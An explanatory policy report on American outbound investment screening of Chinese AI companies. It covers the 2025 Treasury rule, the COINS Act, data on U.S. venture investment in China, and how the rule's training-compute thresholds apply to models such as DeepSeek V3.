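# Outbound investment screening of AI firms: restricting capital as a way to govern AI

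## What outbound investment screening is and how inputs to AI are compared

Outbound investment screening is a government's power to ban, review or require reports of investments that its own residents make abroad. The United States has used it since 2 January 2025, when a Treasury regulation at 31 CFR Part 850 took effect. This regulation (the 2025 rule), which is still in force, bans some American investments in Chinese companies that work on artificial intelligence, computer chips or quantum technology, and requires investors to report others. Congress has since given the program its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), released on 22 October 2026, proposes a broader rule to carry out the Act. The public can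 comment until 7 December, and the Treasury must issue a final version by 13 March 2027.

The rationale for outbound investment screening is that building AI takes a great deal of money, some of the money that reached Chinese developers was American, and a government can tell its own residents where not to invest. Whether this gives a government any real control over AI development is an open question.

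### Foreign buyers, exports and American money

The United States already had two ways to keep sensitive technology from rivals, and outbound screening is easiest to understand as an attempt to cover what they miss.

Inbound screening deals with foreigners who buy American companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, consists of nine senior officials led by the Treasury secretary. It examines takeovers that could give a foreigner control of an American business, some smaller stakes in firms that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some purchases of land. Filing is mostly voluntary, but companies have good reason to file because clearance limits what the committee can do to a deal later, whereas it can at any time challenge a deal it never saw. A full review takes 45 days, and an investigation can add 45 more.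 The committee can clear the deal, negotiate conditions or recommend that the president block it.

Presidents rarely block foreign investments in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), the committee reviewed 347 filings in 2025 and attached conditions to 25 of them. Presidents have prohibited 11 transactions since 1990. The latest was the acquisition of EMCORE, an American semiconductor business, by HieFo, a buyer with Chinese ties.

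Export controls cover goods, software and technical know-how that leave the country. An exporter who wants to send a controlled item to a restricted destination needs a licence, usually from the Commerce Department, and officials can refuse it. For AI, the most important controls are on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, expected these controls to hold back Chinese AI at least in the short term, citing some evidence that Chinese developers of language models relied more on chips from the American company Nvidia than on Chinese ones.

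Suppose a fund in California buys a tenth of an AI start-up in Beijing. CFIUS can't review the deal because no foreigner has acquired an American company, and the Commerce Department has nothing to license because no chip or blueprint has crossed the border. Yet the start-up gains money and probably advice from an experienced American investor. Congress considered covering such deals in 2018, when it rewrote the law on CFIUS. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), lawmakers diluted or dropped the outbound provisions, partly under pressure from business, and reformed export controls instead.

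One later bill would have set up a case-by-case review of outbound deals, which some people called a "reverse CFIUS". Lawyers still use the nickname for the American program, although that program works quite differently. The U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the July 2024 draft of the 2025 rule, ruled out both case-by-case review and licensing. The investor has to work out whether a deal is illegal, legal but reportable, or outside the rule. An investor who gets this wrong risks penalties, and the Treasury can force the sale of a stake that the rule prohibited. No official has to look at a deal before it closes, so the word "screening" slightly overstates what the American program does.

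This arrangement takes little work for the government but is hard on investors, who may lack the information they need. The U.S. Treasury itself asked in the same draft how an investor would find out how much computing power a company had used to train its models, which an outsider has no obvious way to check.

The American program also differs from export controls in that it applies to people and companies rather than goods. A controlled chip remains controlled when somebody resells it in a third country. The outbound rule applies to American people and companies, including their control over foreign funds. Treasury officials made clear in the draft that paying in dollars does not by itself bring a deal under the rule, so a French fund with no Americans behind it can send dollars to Shanghai without breaking it.

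### How a start-up raises money

A young technology company usually has little revenue and few assets to borrow against, so it raises money by selling part of itself. It does this in rounds, often a year or two apart, issuing new shares each time at a price it negotiates with investors. If investors agree that a hypothetical company is worth $80 million and put in $20 million, the company is worth $100 million after the round and the new investors own a fifth of it. The founders' share shrinks with every round, which they accept as long as the company's value keeps growing.

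Much of this money comes from venture capital funds, which are usually partnerships. The *general partner* runs the fund: it finds start-ups, negotiates the price and stays in touch with the founders afterwards. The *limited partners*, who may be wealthy individuals or institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, supply most of the money and leave the choices to the general partner. According to *Starting a Private Fund* (2024), a guide by staff of the SEC, the American securities regulator, limited partners typically promise a sum at the start, and the general partner calls it in gradually as investments come up. Their right to withdraw money early is limited. The partnership agreement sets how the two sides split the profits.

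Venture funds typically take minority stakes, so they can influence a start-up but rarely control it. They make their profit when a larger company buys the start-up or it lists on a stock exchange, usually within about ten years, according to AngelList's *What is a Venture Capital Fund?*. In a listing, or initial public offering, the company offers its shares to the public for the first time. Anyone can then trade them on the exchange, and the fund can begin to sell its stake.

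Americans can therefore invest in a Chinese start-up in several ways. A general partner in California may buy shares directly. A pension fund in Texas may be a limited partner in a Hong Kong fund that buys shares, and may learn the start-up's name only later. A saver in Ohio may buy a few shares after the company goes public. These investors differ greatly in how much they know about the company and how much they can help it. The 2025 rule makes exceptions for publicly traded shares and for some limited partners' stakes.

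### What comes with the money

Officials justified the program by pointing to what investors bring besides cash, which they call *intangible benefits*. President Biden's executive order that started the program, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), lists enhanced standing, managerial assistance, investment and talent networks, market access and easier access to further financing. For example, a partner at the investing fund might sit on the company's board, help hire a chief engineer, introduce the first big customer and persuade other funds to join the next round. In the final text of the 2025 rule, the U.S. Treasury wrote that these benefits often make American investments worth more than their capital alone.

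Reputation is the least obvious of these benefits. Outsiders find it hard to judge a young company with no profits and a technology that few people understand, so they look at who has already invested. Luong gave the example of Easy Tech, a Chinese AI chip company. Intel Capital, the investment arm of the American chipmaker Intel, bought a stake, which raised Easy Tech's profile and, in her account, led a state-backed fund from the Chinese city of Zhuhai to invest as well. If that is right, an American company helped to direct Chinese government money. But this is a single case, and the Zhuhai fund might have invested anyway.

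Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that capital can speed up the development of military-relevant capabilities as surely as a transfer of technology can (quoted in Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

The two rationales lead to different rules. Someone who worries mainly about the help investors give will restrict those who are close to a company and leave passive ones alone, because a passive shareholder gives a Chinese chip designer no advice. The Treasury took this approach in the 2025 rule, which targets deals likely to bring both capital and intangible benefits. Someone who worries about the money will see the exception for publicly traded shares as a loophole, as some members of Congress do. The Congressional Research Service has also asked whether the exceptions for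 passive investment could let Americans contribute to technology with military uses.

The 2025 rule also fits the first rationale awkwardly, because it applies to transactions and people can help a company without one. An American could give a founder in Hangzhou advice and introductions without buying shares, and the rule would not cover that help. The Treasury is assuming that people rarely work that hard for a company they have no stake in, which seems reasonable for most investors.

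The rule is also narrow partly because American governments have generally wanted capital to move freely. Biden called open investment a cornerstone of economic policy in the same order that restricted it. Some business groups fear that foreign competitors will take whatever market share American companies lose in China.

The United States had already restricted purchases of some publicly traded Chinese shares. In November 2020, President Trump barred Americans from buying securities of companies that the Defense Department had named as Chinese military companies (Executive Order 13959). In June 2021, President Biden extended the ban to companies with ties to China's surveillance industry (Executive Order 14032). Those bans cover publicly traded shares of companies on a government list, whereas the 2025 rule exempts publicly traded securities and applies to any company that meets its description,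 even if no official has named it. According to Egan, Leiter and colleagues in *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, the COINS Act will also require Americans to sell their remaining holdings in the listed companies by a deadline that regulations have yet to set.

### What a large AI model needs

A large AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of numerical settings while processing huge quantities of text, images or other data. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs: the data the model learns from, the algorithms used to build and train it, and the computing power, or *compute*, that carries out the arithmetic, now on thousands of specialised chips at once. Skilled staff have to produce and combine all three.

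Developers can substitute one input for another to some extent. The researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper had roughly as much data and compute as earlier researchers, but they had a better idea. Most inputs still cost money, which developers spend on chips, electricity, data and salaries. Compute is the most conspicuous expense, as a data centre large enough for frontier training can cost up to several billion dollars to build.

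### Four properties of an input

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", a paper by nineteen people including researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argues that compute is the input a government could most usefully control. It gives two reasons: compute is important for the most capable models, and it has four properties that make it practical to govern.

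*Detectability* is how easily an outsider can discover that somebody is using the input. For example, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs 2,500 eight-chip machines that each draw 10.2 kilowatts, for a total of more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A building that uses that much power is hard to hide, although a determined government could put one underground. Finding the building also does not reveal what the chips are computing.

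*Excludability* is the degree to which someone can keep a particular user from obtaining an input. Whoever has a chip can refuse to let others use it, and a cloud company that rents out chips can cut off a customer. Ideas are harder to withhold. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. A chip also has limited capacity, so one user's work displaces another's, while any number of people can read the same paper.

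*Quantifiability* means that an outsider can measure how much of the input someone has. A regulator can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Nobody can measure talent this way, and about the best available substitute, counting a scientist's citations, favours older researchers and crowded fields.

The last property is a *concentrated supply chain*, in which a few companies control a step that everybody else depends on. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. A government that can persuade ASML or the Dutch government can influence every factory that wants one of these machines.

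Sastry and colleagues argued that these properties would help governments see who is developing what, steer resources towards beneficial uses, and enforce rules. They scored each input high, medium or low on every property. Compute scored high on all four, and no other input scored high on any. Talent came closest, scoring medium on everything except quantifiability, where it scored low. Algorithms scored low on detectability and excludability and medium on the rest. Data was just as hard to detect as algorithms and had the least concentrated supply of the four inputs, but they judged it somewhat easier to withhold than algorithms.

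The paper's scores are judgements rather than measurements. The paper also acknowledges that its focus on deep learning, which needs far more computing power than some other approaches to AI, makes compute look more important. Some specialised systems, including ones with military uses, can do damage with much less compute. The paper does not score money as an input.

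## American investors in Chinese AI companies before the restrictions

Until January 2025, American law put almost no limits on buying shares in a private Chinese AI company. Investors did not have to report these purchases to the government either, so officials who wanted to restrict this investment did not know how much there was.

The best count comes from *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (Weinstein and Luong, 2023), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Weinstein and Luong searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, and found 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. American investors, 167 in all, took part in 401 of these deals (17%). Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, or 37% of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies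 raised in total.

### Why 37% is an upper bound

The 37% is an upper limit on the American share of the money. If a Californian fund pays $5 million towards a Beijing start-up's $100 million round, the 37% includes the whole $100 million, because the database often gives the size of a round and the names of the investors but not what each one paid. Weinstein and Luong wrote that they did not know how much of the $40.2 billion was American. Some coverage omitted this caveat. Nikkei Asia's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, for example, reported that American investors had put more than $40 billion into the 251 companies.

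The real share may be much lower. Dividing the totals by the number of deals gives an average of about $100 million for deals with an American investor and about $37 million for deals without one. These averages are rough because some deals probably have no published price, but they suggest that Americans joined some very large rounds, which tend to have many investors.

However, the ceiling applies only to deals that Crunchbase recorded. The database relies heavily on public announcements and voluntary submissions from companies and investors, so it misses undisclosed deals. It also lists the fund that bought the shares but not the limited partners whose money the fund invests. If a Hong Kong fund invests a Texan pension fund's money, the deal can appear to involve no American investor. Weinstein and Luong acknowledged several gaps in what they could track, and concluded that the American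 government was unable to monitor or measure these flows.

Americans mostly invested in early-stage companies. The CSET study classed 91% of the American deals as venture investments, a category that includes small first rounds raised from wealthy individuals and seed funds. This is a share of deals, so it is weak evidence of where most of the dollars went. Weinstein told Nikkei Asia that these companies were far from a stock-market listing and still getting set up, which is when an investor's name and contacts help most.

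She also thought that Chinese AI companies would find money with or without American investors. The data partly support this view. Where no American took part, Chinese investors acting alone made 92% of the deals and supplied at least 71% of the value. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn's note *Congress Ramps Up Investigations of US Venture Capital Firms* (2023), the CSET study expressed doubt that screening would have a "long-term crippling effect" on Chinese AI.

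### The venture firms and the companies they backed

GGV Capital, a Californian venture firm that had worked in China since 2005, was the most active American investor, with 43 deals by CSET's count. Qualcomm Ventures and Intel Capital, the investment arms of two American chipmakers, had 13 and 11 deals respectively.

In July 2023 the bipartisan House Select Committee on the CCP asked four Californian firms, GGV, Qualcomm Ventures, GSR Ventures and Walden International, about their Chinese investments. It extended the inquiry to Sequoia Capital in October. According to the committee's report, *The CCP's Investors* (2024), the five firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies that worked with the country's military, facilitated human rights abuses or strengthened its chip industry, including more than $1.9 billion in AI companies.

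Most of that total was the $1.4 billion that Sequoia and its China arm put into ByteDance, the parent of TikTok. The committee included ByteDance because of its links with Chinese police, propaganda officials and blacklisted firms. The other $500 million or so went to 25 companies in investments that began between 2003 and 2022.

Much of the $500 million may not have been American money. About $320 million of it was in Chinese yuan, according to the committee's entries for individual companies. American venture firms ran yuan funds alongside their dollar funds, in some cases to invest in industries where China restricts foreign ownership, and a yuan fund may have only Chinese limited partners. Sequoia told the committee that its yuan funds had no American limited partners. The committee counted yuan investments anyway, reasoning that the two kinds of fund often shared partners, professional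 networks and a brand. That makes sense if the concern is the help that investors give, but it inflates the total for anyone worried about American savings paying for Chinese weapons.

Sequoia's China arm invested about $81 million in 4Paradigm, an AI software company. Of that, $76 million was in yuan and only $5 million came from a dollar fund with American limited partners. 4Paradigm contracted with the People's Liberation Army's Armored Forces Academy to provide software for command decisions. Luong dated the contract to 2020, five years after Sequoia China first invested, so a careful investor in 2015 could not have found it.

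GGV had more warning about Megvii, a facial recognition company in which it invested more than $15 million starting in February 2019. In an internal memorandum from November 2018, GGV noted with approval that China's Ministry of Public Security used Megvii's technology. Surveillance projects brought in about two-thirds of Megvii's revenue in the year GGV invested. GGV told the committee that Megvii's prospectus described the technology as intended for civil purposes, and that it had not known of any abuse. GGV has since tried to sell its stake but found few buyers.

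A third company, SenseTime, also sells facial recognition. Qualcomm Ventures invested $19 million in SenseTime in 2017 and 2018. It finished selling its stake in November 2022, three years after the American government first blacklisted the company over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

Qualcomm Ventures could legally keep its shares for those three years because the main blacklist, the Commerce Department's Entity List, restricts exports but not investment. An American fund could still buy a listed company's shares privately. In October 2021, for example, Walden invested more than $35 million in SJSemi, a chip company the department had listed about a year earlier for its military ties. The committee wanted Congress to ban investment in listed companies. It also asked for restrictions on whole sectors, since a young company may gain military customers only after raising money, as 4Paradigm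 did.

The committee argued that its totals understate American investment. They surely do, since it examined only five firms and those firms did not hand over everything. GSR Ventures cited Chinese data privacy rules when it declined to give exact amounts for some companies, and another firm said that its staff in China were "scared to death" of providing basic information. But the report doesn't show how common military ties are among Chinese AI companies with American backers, because the committee chose firms that were especially active in China and then looked for their most troubling investments. Some of the ties are also fairly weak. For example, the report lists a maker of warehouse robots among the companies that support the military or its contractors, partly because the company sought a contract with a state-owned defence group.

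### What foreign investors added

The venture firms have spoken highly of their own help. Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, sat on the board of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, from 2001 to 2018. He said he had advised AMEC, which makes equipment for chip factories, on strategy and team building, and had brought it shareholders, partners and customers. GGV ran a financial training programme with Tsinghua University for companies it had backed, one of which said GGV's American partners took Chinese founders to Silicon Valley to meet people. The committee took such statements as evidence that American investors are uniquely valuable, but venture firms advertise their help to compete for founders, so they have a reason to exaggerate it.

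The effect of American investment on these companies is hard to measure because good investors pick companies that are already likely to succeed. A start-up that thrives after Sequoia invests might have thrived anyway.

Guo and Jiang make the most careful attempt to separate the two in *Venture Capital Investment and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Firms*. They identified 258 venture-backed companies in a census of Chinese manufacturers with annual revenue above 5 million yuan, covering 1998 to 2007. They matched these with unbacked companies in the same industry and place that had been about as profitable before the investment, and compared their later performance.

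Matching can't remove unrecorded differences, such as a founder's talent. Guo and Jiang therefore also used the number of companies from the same city that had gone public in the previous year. Local listings attract venture investors, who hope to sell their shares the same way, but should not otherwise affect how well a company does. That assumption may not hold, because a city with many listings may have a booming economy that helps its companies directly.

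Researchers found that venture investors chose better companies. Profitability and labour productivity then rose more in those companies than in companies without venture money, but sales growth and research spending did not. When the researchers separated the investors by origin, only the companies with foreign backers showed statistically significant improvements in profitability, productivity and research spending.

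This is evidence that foreign investors contributed more than money, but the domestic competition was weak. Most Chinese venture firms at the time were offshoots of local governments, large corporations or universities. Former officials and managers of state companies ran many of them, often with no experience in venture investing, and the staff held no shares in the firm. The limited partnership, which ties a fund manager's pay to the fund's profits, became legal in China only in June 2007. Guo and Jiang may have measured the difference between private and state-run investors as much as the difference between foreign and Chinese ones. Luong described the Chinese venture market as maturing, partly because of foreign capital and networks, so foreign investors' advantage has probably shrunk.

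Later studies have larger samples but measure success from the investor's point of view. *The Benefit of Cross-Border Investments* (Bertoni et al., 2022) examined 22,602 investments in 14,618 private Chinese companies between 2007 and 2016. Foreign investments were significantly more likely to end in a successful exit, meaning that the investor could sell at a good moment, and the result held in tests for reverse causality. *Foreign venture capitalists and the internationalization of entrepreneurial companies* (Humphery-Jenner and Suchard, 2013) found that foreign investors made a Chinese company more likely to list on a foreign exchange and to use a top lawyer, banker or accountant when it did.

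*Ownership structure, insider behavior, and IPO performance of SMEs* covers 783 smaller companies that listed in China between 2009 and 2012, and finds that those with venture backing performed no better than the rest. However, it covers venture capital in general, and only companies that had already reached the stock market. If venture investors mainly help companies get that far, the sample would not show that benefit.

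Foreign investors probably made Chinese companies more profitable in the early 2000s, and they helped later ones list on foreign stock markets. It is unknown whether Americans did better than other foreign investors, or whether any of them made Chinese AI more capable. None of these studies looked at AI companies separately or measured technical progress, and their newest data are from 2016, before the large language models that now worry US officials.

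### The decline before any rule applied

American investment in China fell long before the government restricted it. American venture investment there peaked at $17.4 billion in 2018, according to Fortune's *China tech venture capital boom goes cold* (2020), and the research firm Rhodium Group expected only $4 billion for 2019. Figures from S&P Global Market Intelligence, which also include private equity and takeovers, show that American investment in 2022 was 72% below its 2018 peak. The American share of this wider market fell from about a third historically to less than a tenth by 2022, and early signs for 2024 pointed to about 1%. Both series peak in 2018, about five years before President Biden's executive order of August 2023.

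These totals cover all industries, and a few very large deals can change them substantially. In the last quarter of 2019, for example, one data centre operator received more than half of the venture capital invested in Chinese technology start-ups.

Expected regulation does not explain the first drop well. Congress had considered screening outbound deals in 2018 and decided against it, so investors had little reason to expect a ban soon. The fall was also not specific to Americans, since total venture investment in Chinese technology start-ups halved in the year to the end of 2019. TechNode's *VC roundup no sign of tech war in China VC flows* (August 2020) compared American investment with this broader slump and found nothing unusual, although some of the investors and analysts it interviewed thought that politics would eventually affect investment.

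Politics may already have been reducing investment less directly, through tariffs. Chen, Gong and Li (2022), in *Coming to the Rescue*, compared Chinese industries hit hard by the trade war with those it mostly spared, before and after it began. Independent venture funds cut back more in the hard-hit industries, partly because they had become less likely to sell their stakes successfully, but government funds did not cut back. Independent funds include private Chinese ones, so this result concerns business prospects and offers little evidence about Americans' fear of their own regulators.

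China then cracked down on its technology companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, days before its listing. In July 2021 they opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York. Congress was also making American listings harder. Under a law passed in December 2020, Chinese companies could be removed from American exchanges if inspectors could not examine their audits.

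In *China's Experience in Building a Venture Capital Sector*, Malkin (2021) called overseas listings the most reliable way for foreign venture investors to earn dollars from China, because the channels for taking profits out of the mainland were unclear. A fund that doubts it can sell its shares in New York has good reason not to invest, even if both governments welcome its money. The route never closed completely, and Luong counted 252 Chinese companies on the three largest American exchanges in 2023.

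The Chinese economy was slowing as well. Luong cited forecasts of 4.5% annual growth, against about 10% in the boom years. Luong also calculated that China's government guidance funds, which use public money to draw other investors into favoured industries, raised 35% less in 2022 than the year before. These funds faced no threat of restrictions from the American Treasury, so their decline suggests that much of the American retreat in 2022 would have happened anyway.

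I would not conclude that Washington had no influence.

### Sequoia and GGV leave their China businesses

The threat of American rules had its clearest effect on two of the largest venture firms, which both decided to separate their American and Chinese businesses. Sequoia had entered China in 2005 with local partners. Its American and Chinese arms shared profits, contacts and some office functions, and American staff invested in the Chinese funds. In June 2023 Sequoia announced that its China business would become a separate company, now called HongShan. One of GGV's managing partners had described the firm in 2018 as "one fund" across both countries, but it announced its own separation in September 2023.

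Sequoia acted before the House committee sent any letters, but while the Biden administration was openly preparing restrictions. GGV made its announcement two months after receiving the committee's letter. The committee drew attention to the timing, while GGV said it had been changing its approach to China since 2018. Both explanations could be true. Several of the firms also pointed out that they had gone into China when American policy encouraged it.

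The separations probably reduced the help that Chinese founders received from California, as the committee accepted, but they did much less to reduce American funding. In 2023 Americans were still the largest single source of capital for Sequoia's China business, and the separation did not prevent American pension funds or university endowments from investing in HongShan. The committee worried that the coming rules would not cover some of this money after the split, because a Chinese firm would be making the investments. HongShan's predecessor had meanwhile begun investing in the new generation of AI companies, and from March 2023 it put $30 million into Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi chatbot.

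## The American rule in force since January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023, two months after Sequoia announced that it would separate its China business. In it, he declared a national emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies with military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber uses, and told the Treasury to write regulations on American investment in those technologies in those countries. The order itself did not ban any investment. Its annex lists only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern.

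Biden had to declare an emergency because his authority came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners once he has declared one. Using this law spared him another fight in Congress, which had dropped similar provisions in 2018, but it also meant that a later president could end the program alone. Under the COINS Act, ending the program would now effectively require Congress to agree, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026). The same note reports that the Treasury confirmed in December 2025 that the 2025 rule stays in effect until regulations under the new Act replace it.

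Under the order, investments that "may contribute" to the threat would be *notifiable*, meaning they are legal but must be reported, and those that pose a "particularly acute" threat would be *prohibited*. The Treasury spent fifteen months deciding which investments belonged in each category, a process that included two rounds of public comment and more than 100 letters. It published the final text on 15 November 2024. The rule applies to deals that close on or after 2 January 2025, even if the parties signed the contract earlier.

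As in the draft, nobody approves these deals in advance. One commenter asked for a licensing system for AI investments, under which a company could show that its technology would not reach the military. The U.S. Treasury refused, partly because reviewing each deal would take too much time and staff, and partly because it expected to reject most applicants. An investor can ask for an exemption in the national interest, but the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) says the Treasury will grant one only in exceptional circumstances.

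A fund in California that wants to buy a tenth of an AI start-up in Beijing has to ask whether it is a US person, whether the rule covers this kind of deal, whether the start-up counts as Chinese, what the start-up does, and whether an exception applies.

### Which investors and deals the rule covers

The first question is whether the investor is a *US person*, and the fund in California clearly is. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone physically in the United States. So a French fund manager becomes a US person during a week of meetings in New York, although her employer in Paris does not. When commenters objected, the U.S. Treasury replied that people pick up knowledge and contacts in the United States that could help a Chinese company, and that travellers can plan around the rule.

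Buying shares is the simplest *covered transaction*. The rule also covers convertible debt, a loan that the lender can later exchange for shares. Start-ups often raise early money this way because it lets them delay agreeing with investors on what the company is worth. The loan and the later exchange count as separate transactions, so an investor may have to report the same money twice. The Treasury considered counting only the loan but kept both because it wanted to see how often such loans are exchanged for shares.

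The rule does not cover an ordinary loan, but it does cover a loan that gives the lender a share of profits or a right to appoint directors. It also covers a joint venture with a Chinese partner, wherever it operates, if the venture will do one of the listed activities. An American company's purchase of land or a factory in China is covered if the company plans to start such an activity there, even if the activity never begins. Officials can look for evidence of the plan in board presentations and pitches to investors.

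The rule does not cover licensing, consulting or purchasing contracts unless somebody uses them to get around it. A bank that wires the money for a prohibited deal does not break the rule just by doing so, even if it knows what the money is for.

Funds are harder to regulate because limited partners supply money without choosing the investments. If the fund is American, the rule doesn't cover its limited partners, since the fund itself must comply. If the fund is foreign, the rule covers an American limited partner's stake if the investor knew on joining that the fund would probably invest in Chinese chip, quantum or AI companies, and the fund then makes a deal that would be covered if an American made it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury gives the example of a fund whose prospectus mentions leading AI companies in China. A year after raising its money, the fund buys a stake in one of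 them. If that purchase would have been illegal for an American, the limited partner's original investment becomes a prohibited transaction.

This partly addresses the House committee's concern about HongShan, the former Sequoia China. An American university endowment that invests in a new foreign fund run by HongShan can't defend the investment just by saying that a Chinese firm picked the companies. It can still invest under one of the exceptions described below.

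### Which companies count as Chinese

The start-up in Beijing is a *person of a country of concern*, as is any company that has its headquarters or main place of business in China or is organised under Chinese law. A company anywhere else also qualifies if Chinese people, companies or government bodies together hold at least half of its shares, its votes or the voting power of its board. For example, a company in Singapore with six Chinese citizens among its ten directors qualifies, provided that none of the six is also an American citizen or permanent resident.

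The rule also counts indirect ownership without reducing it at each step. If a Chinese company owns half of a Dutch company that owns half of a Malaysian one, the Malaysian business still counts as Chinese, even though the Chinese company's economic share of it is only a quarter.

The definition can also cover a California start-up whose founder and majority owner is a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa. A commenter raised this case, but the U.S. Treasury kept the definition, reasoning that the founder still has ties to China. If the founder got a green card, the company would no longer meet the definition, assuming it had no other Chinese owners.

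A company that is Chinese in this sense and does one of the listed activities is a *covered foreign person*. A company does not become one just by buying a listed product, so a Chinese hospital that buys an AI system is not covered.

A company, whatever its nationality, is also a covered foreign person if it holds a stake in, a board seat on or contractual control over such Chinese companies and more than half of its revenue, profit, capital spending or operating costs comes from them. The Treasury's guidance describes a holding company that gets 30% of its net income from one covered company and 21% from another. It is covered because the two shares add up to 51%. If the 30% were a share of capital spending instead, the investor could not add the two figures, because they would measure different things, and the holding company would not be covered. This test covers offshore holding companies,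 but according to Cleary Gottlieb it has also left some listed multinationals with Chinese subsidiaries unsure of their status.

### The AI tiers

Whether a deal is prohibited or notifiable depends on what the company does. For AI, the U.S. Treasury based its criteria on what a system is for and how much computing power went into training it. A system needs to meet only one of these criteria.

| | Prohibited | Notifiable |
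|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Designed only for such a use, or the company intends such a use | Designed for such a use, but not exclusively, and the company does not intend it |
| Other uses the company intends | None | Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing, control of robots |
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^23 operations |
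| Training compute, mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^24 operations | More than 10^23 operations |

The first row is difficult to apply because a system that recognises faces in a crowd can serve a shopping centre or a police force. The legal status of an investment in its maker may therefore depend on what the company's managers intend. The U.S. Department of the Treasury expects investors to learn this from discussions before the deal. That works if the founders are candid, but those who know the rule have good reason not to mention any plans for police use.

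A company "develops" an AI system if it does any of the work that comes before mass production, including substantially modifying somebody else's model, for which the guidance gives the example of removing safeguards. The definition could cover many start-ups that have never trained a large model but sell products built on a modified one. A company that adapts a model only for internal, non-commercial use is usually exempt. A Chinese bank can therefore tune a model to spot intruders on its own network without becoming a covered foreign person, but it would become one if it tuned the model for mass surveillance.

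The compute thresholds are meant to catch general-purpose models, which have no single use. The July 2024 draft offered three options for the prohibition threshold: 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Several commenters wanted 10^26, the most permissive, which was also a threshold in Biden's executive order on AI. The Treasury chose 10^25 after reviewing which existing models exceeded each threshold, and wrote that its choice captured a number of Chinese models with implications for national security. It set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, although one commenter had called the link between training compute and biological risk inconclusive.

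Another commenter suggested restricting investment in the computing clusters needed to train frontier models, so that the rule could apply before a model existed. The Treasury promised to consider the idea later, but said it needed more time to avoid restricting investment in clusters that serve ordinary commercial customers. It also promised to review the thresholds periodically, and the rule proposed in October 2026 would drop them.

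### Calculating training compute

Training compute is easy to estimate for a model whose developer has published two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Parameters* are the numerical settings that training adjusts, and *tokens* are the pieces of text, typically a word or part of one, that the model processes. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the 6.

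Many recent models use a design called a mixture of experts, which sends each token to only a few specialised parts of the network. Only the parameters in those parts, called the *active* parameters, are used in the arithmetic for that token, so only they belong in the formula.

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024, weeks after the Treasury published the rule. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

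6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is 33 times the notification threshold but only a third of the prohibition threshold. On compute alone, an American investor could have bought private shares in DeepSeek just after the rule took effect, if they notified the Treasury. An investor who mistakenly used V3's total of 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10^25 operations and conclude that the deal was prohibited.

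V3 was one of the strongest openly available models in the world at the time. A model of its active size would need about 45 trillion training tokens, three times as many as V3 had, to cross the 10^25 threshold. If the threshold was meant to separate models that threaten national security from the rest, its ability to do so was already doubtful before the rule took effect.

The lower threshold covers much smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 2025, is small enough for researchers with modest equipment to adapt. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that it has 3.3 billion active parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 7.1 × 10^23 operations, about seven times the notification threshold. An investment in a private company whose only product was this model would therefore be notifiable. Alibaba's shares trade on an exchange,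 however, so the exception for listed securities would usually apply to buying them.

These estimates may be too low for legal purposes because the formula as applied here covers only the main training run, whereas the rule counts all the computing power used to train the system. The U.S. Department of the Treasury also told investors to add up the computing power used to train every model that goes into a system. If a company trains one model by transferring knowledge from another, a technique called distillation, the total includes the training of both.

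That instruction could matter a great deal when a start-up trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose the small model took 10^22 operations to train and the large one took 2 × 10^25. The start-up's own training is far below even the notification threshold, but the combined total is above the prohibition threshold. The guidance makes no exception for a large model that belongs to somebody else, such as an American company that has never published its training compute. On a literal reading, the investor would have to estimate a number that neither side of the deal knows.

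### Chips, quantum technology and blacklisted companies

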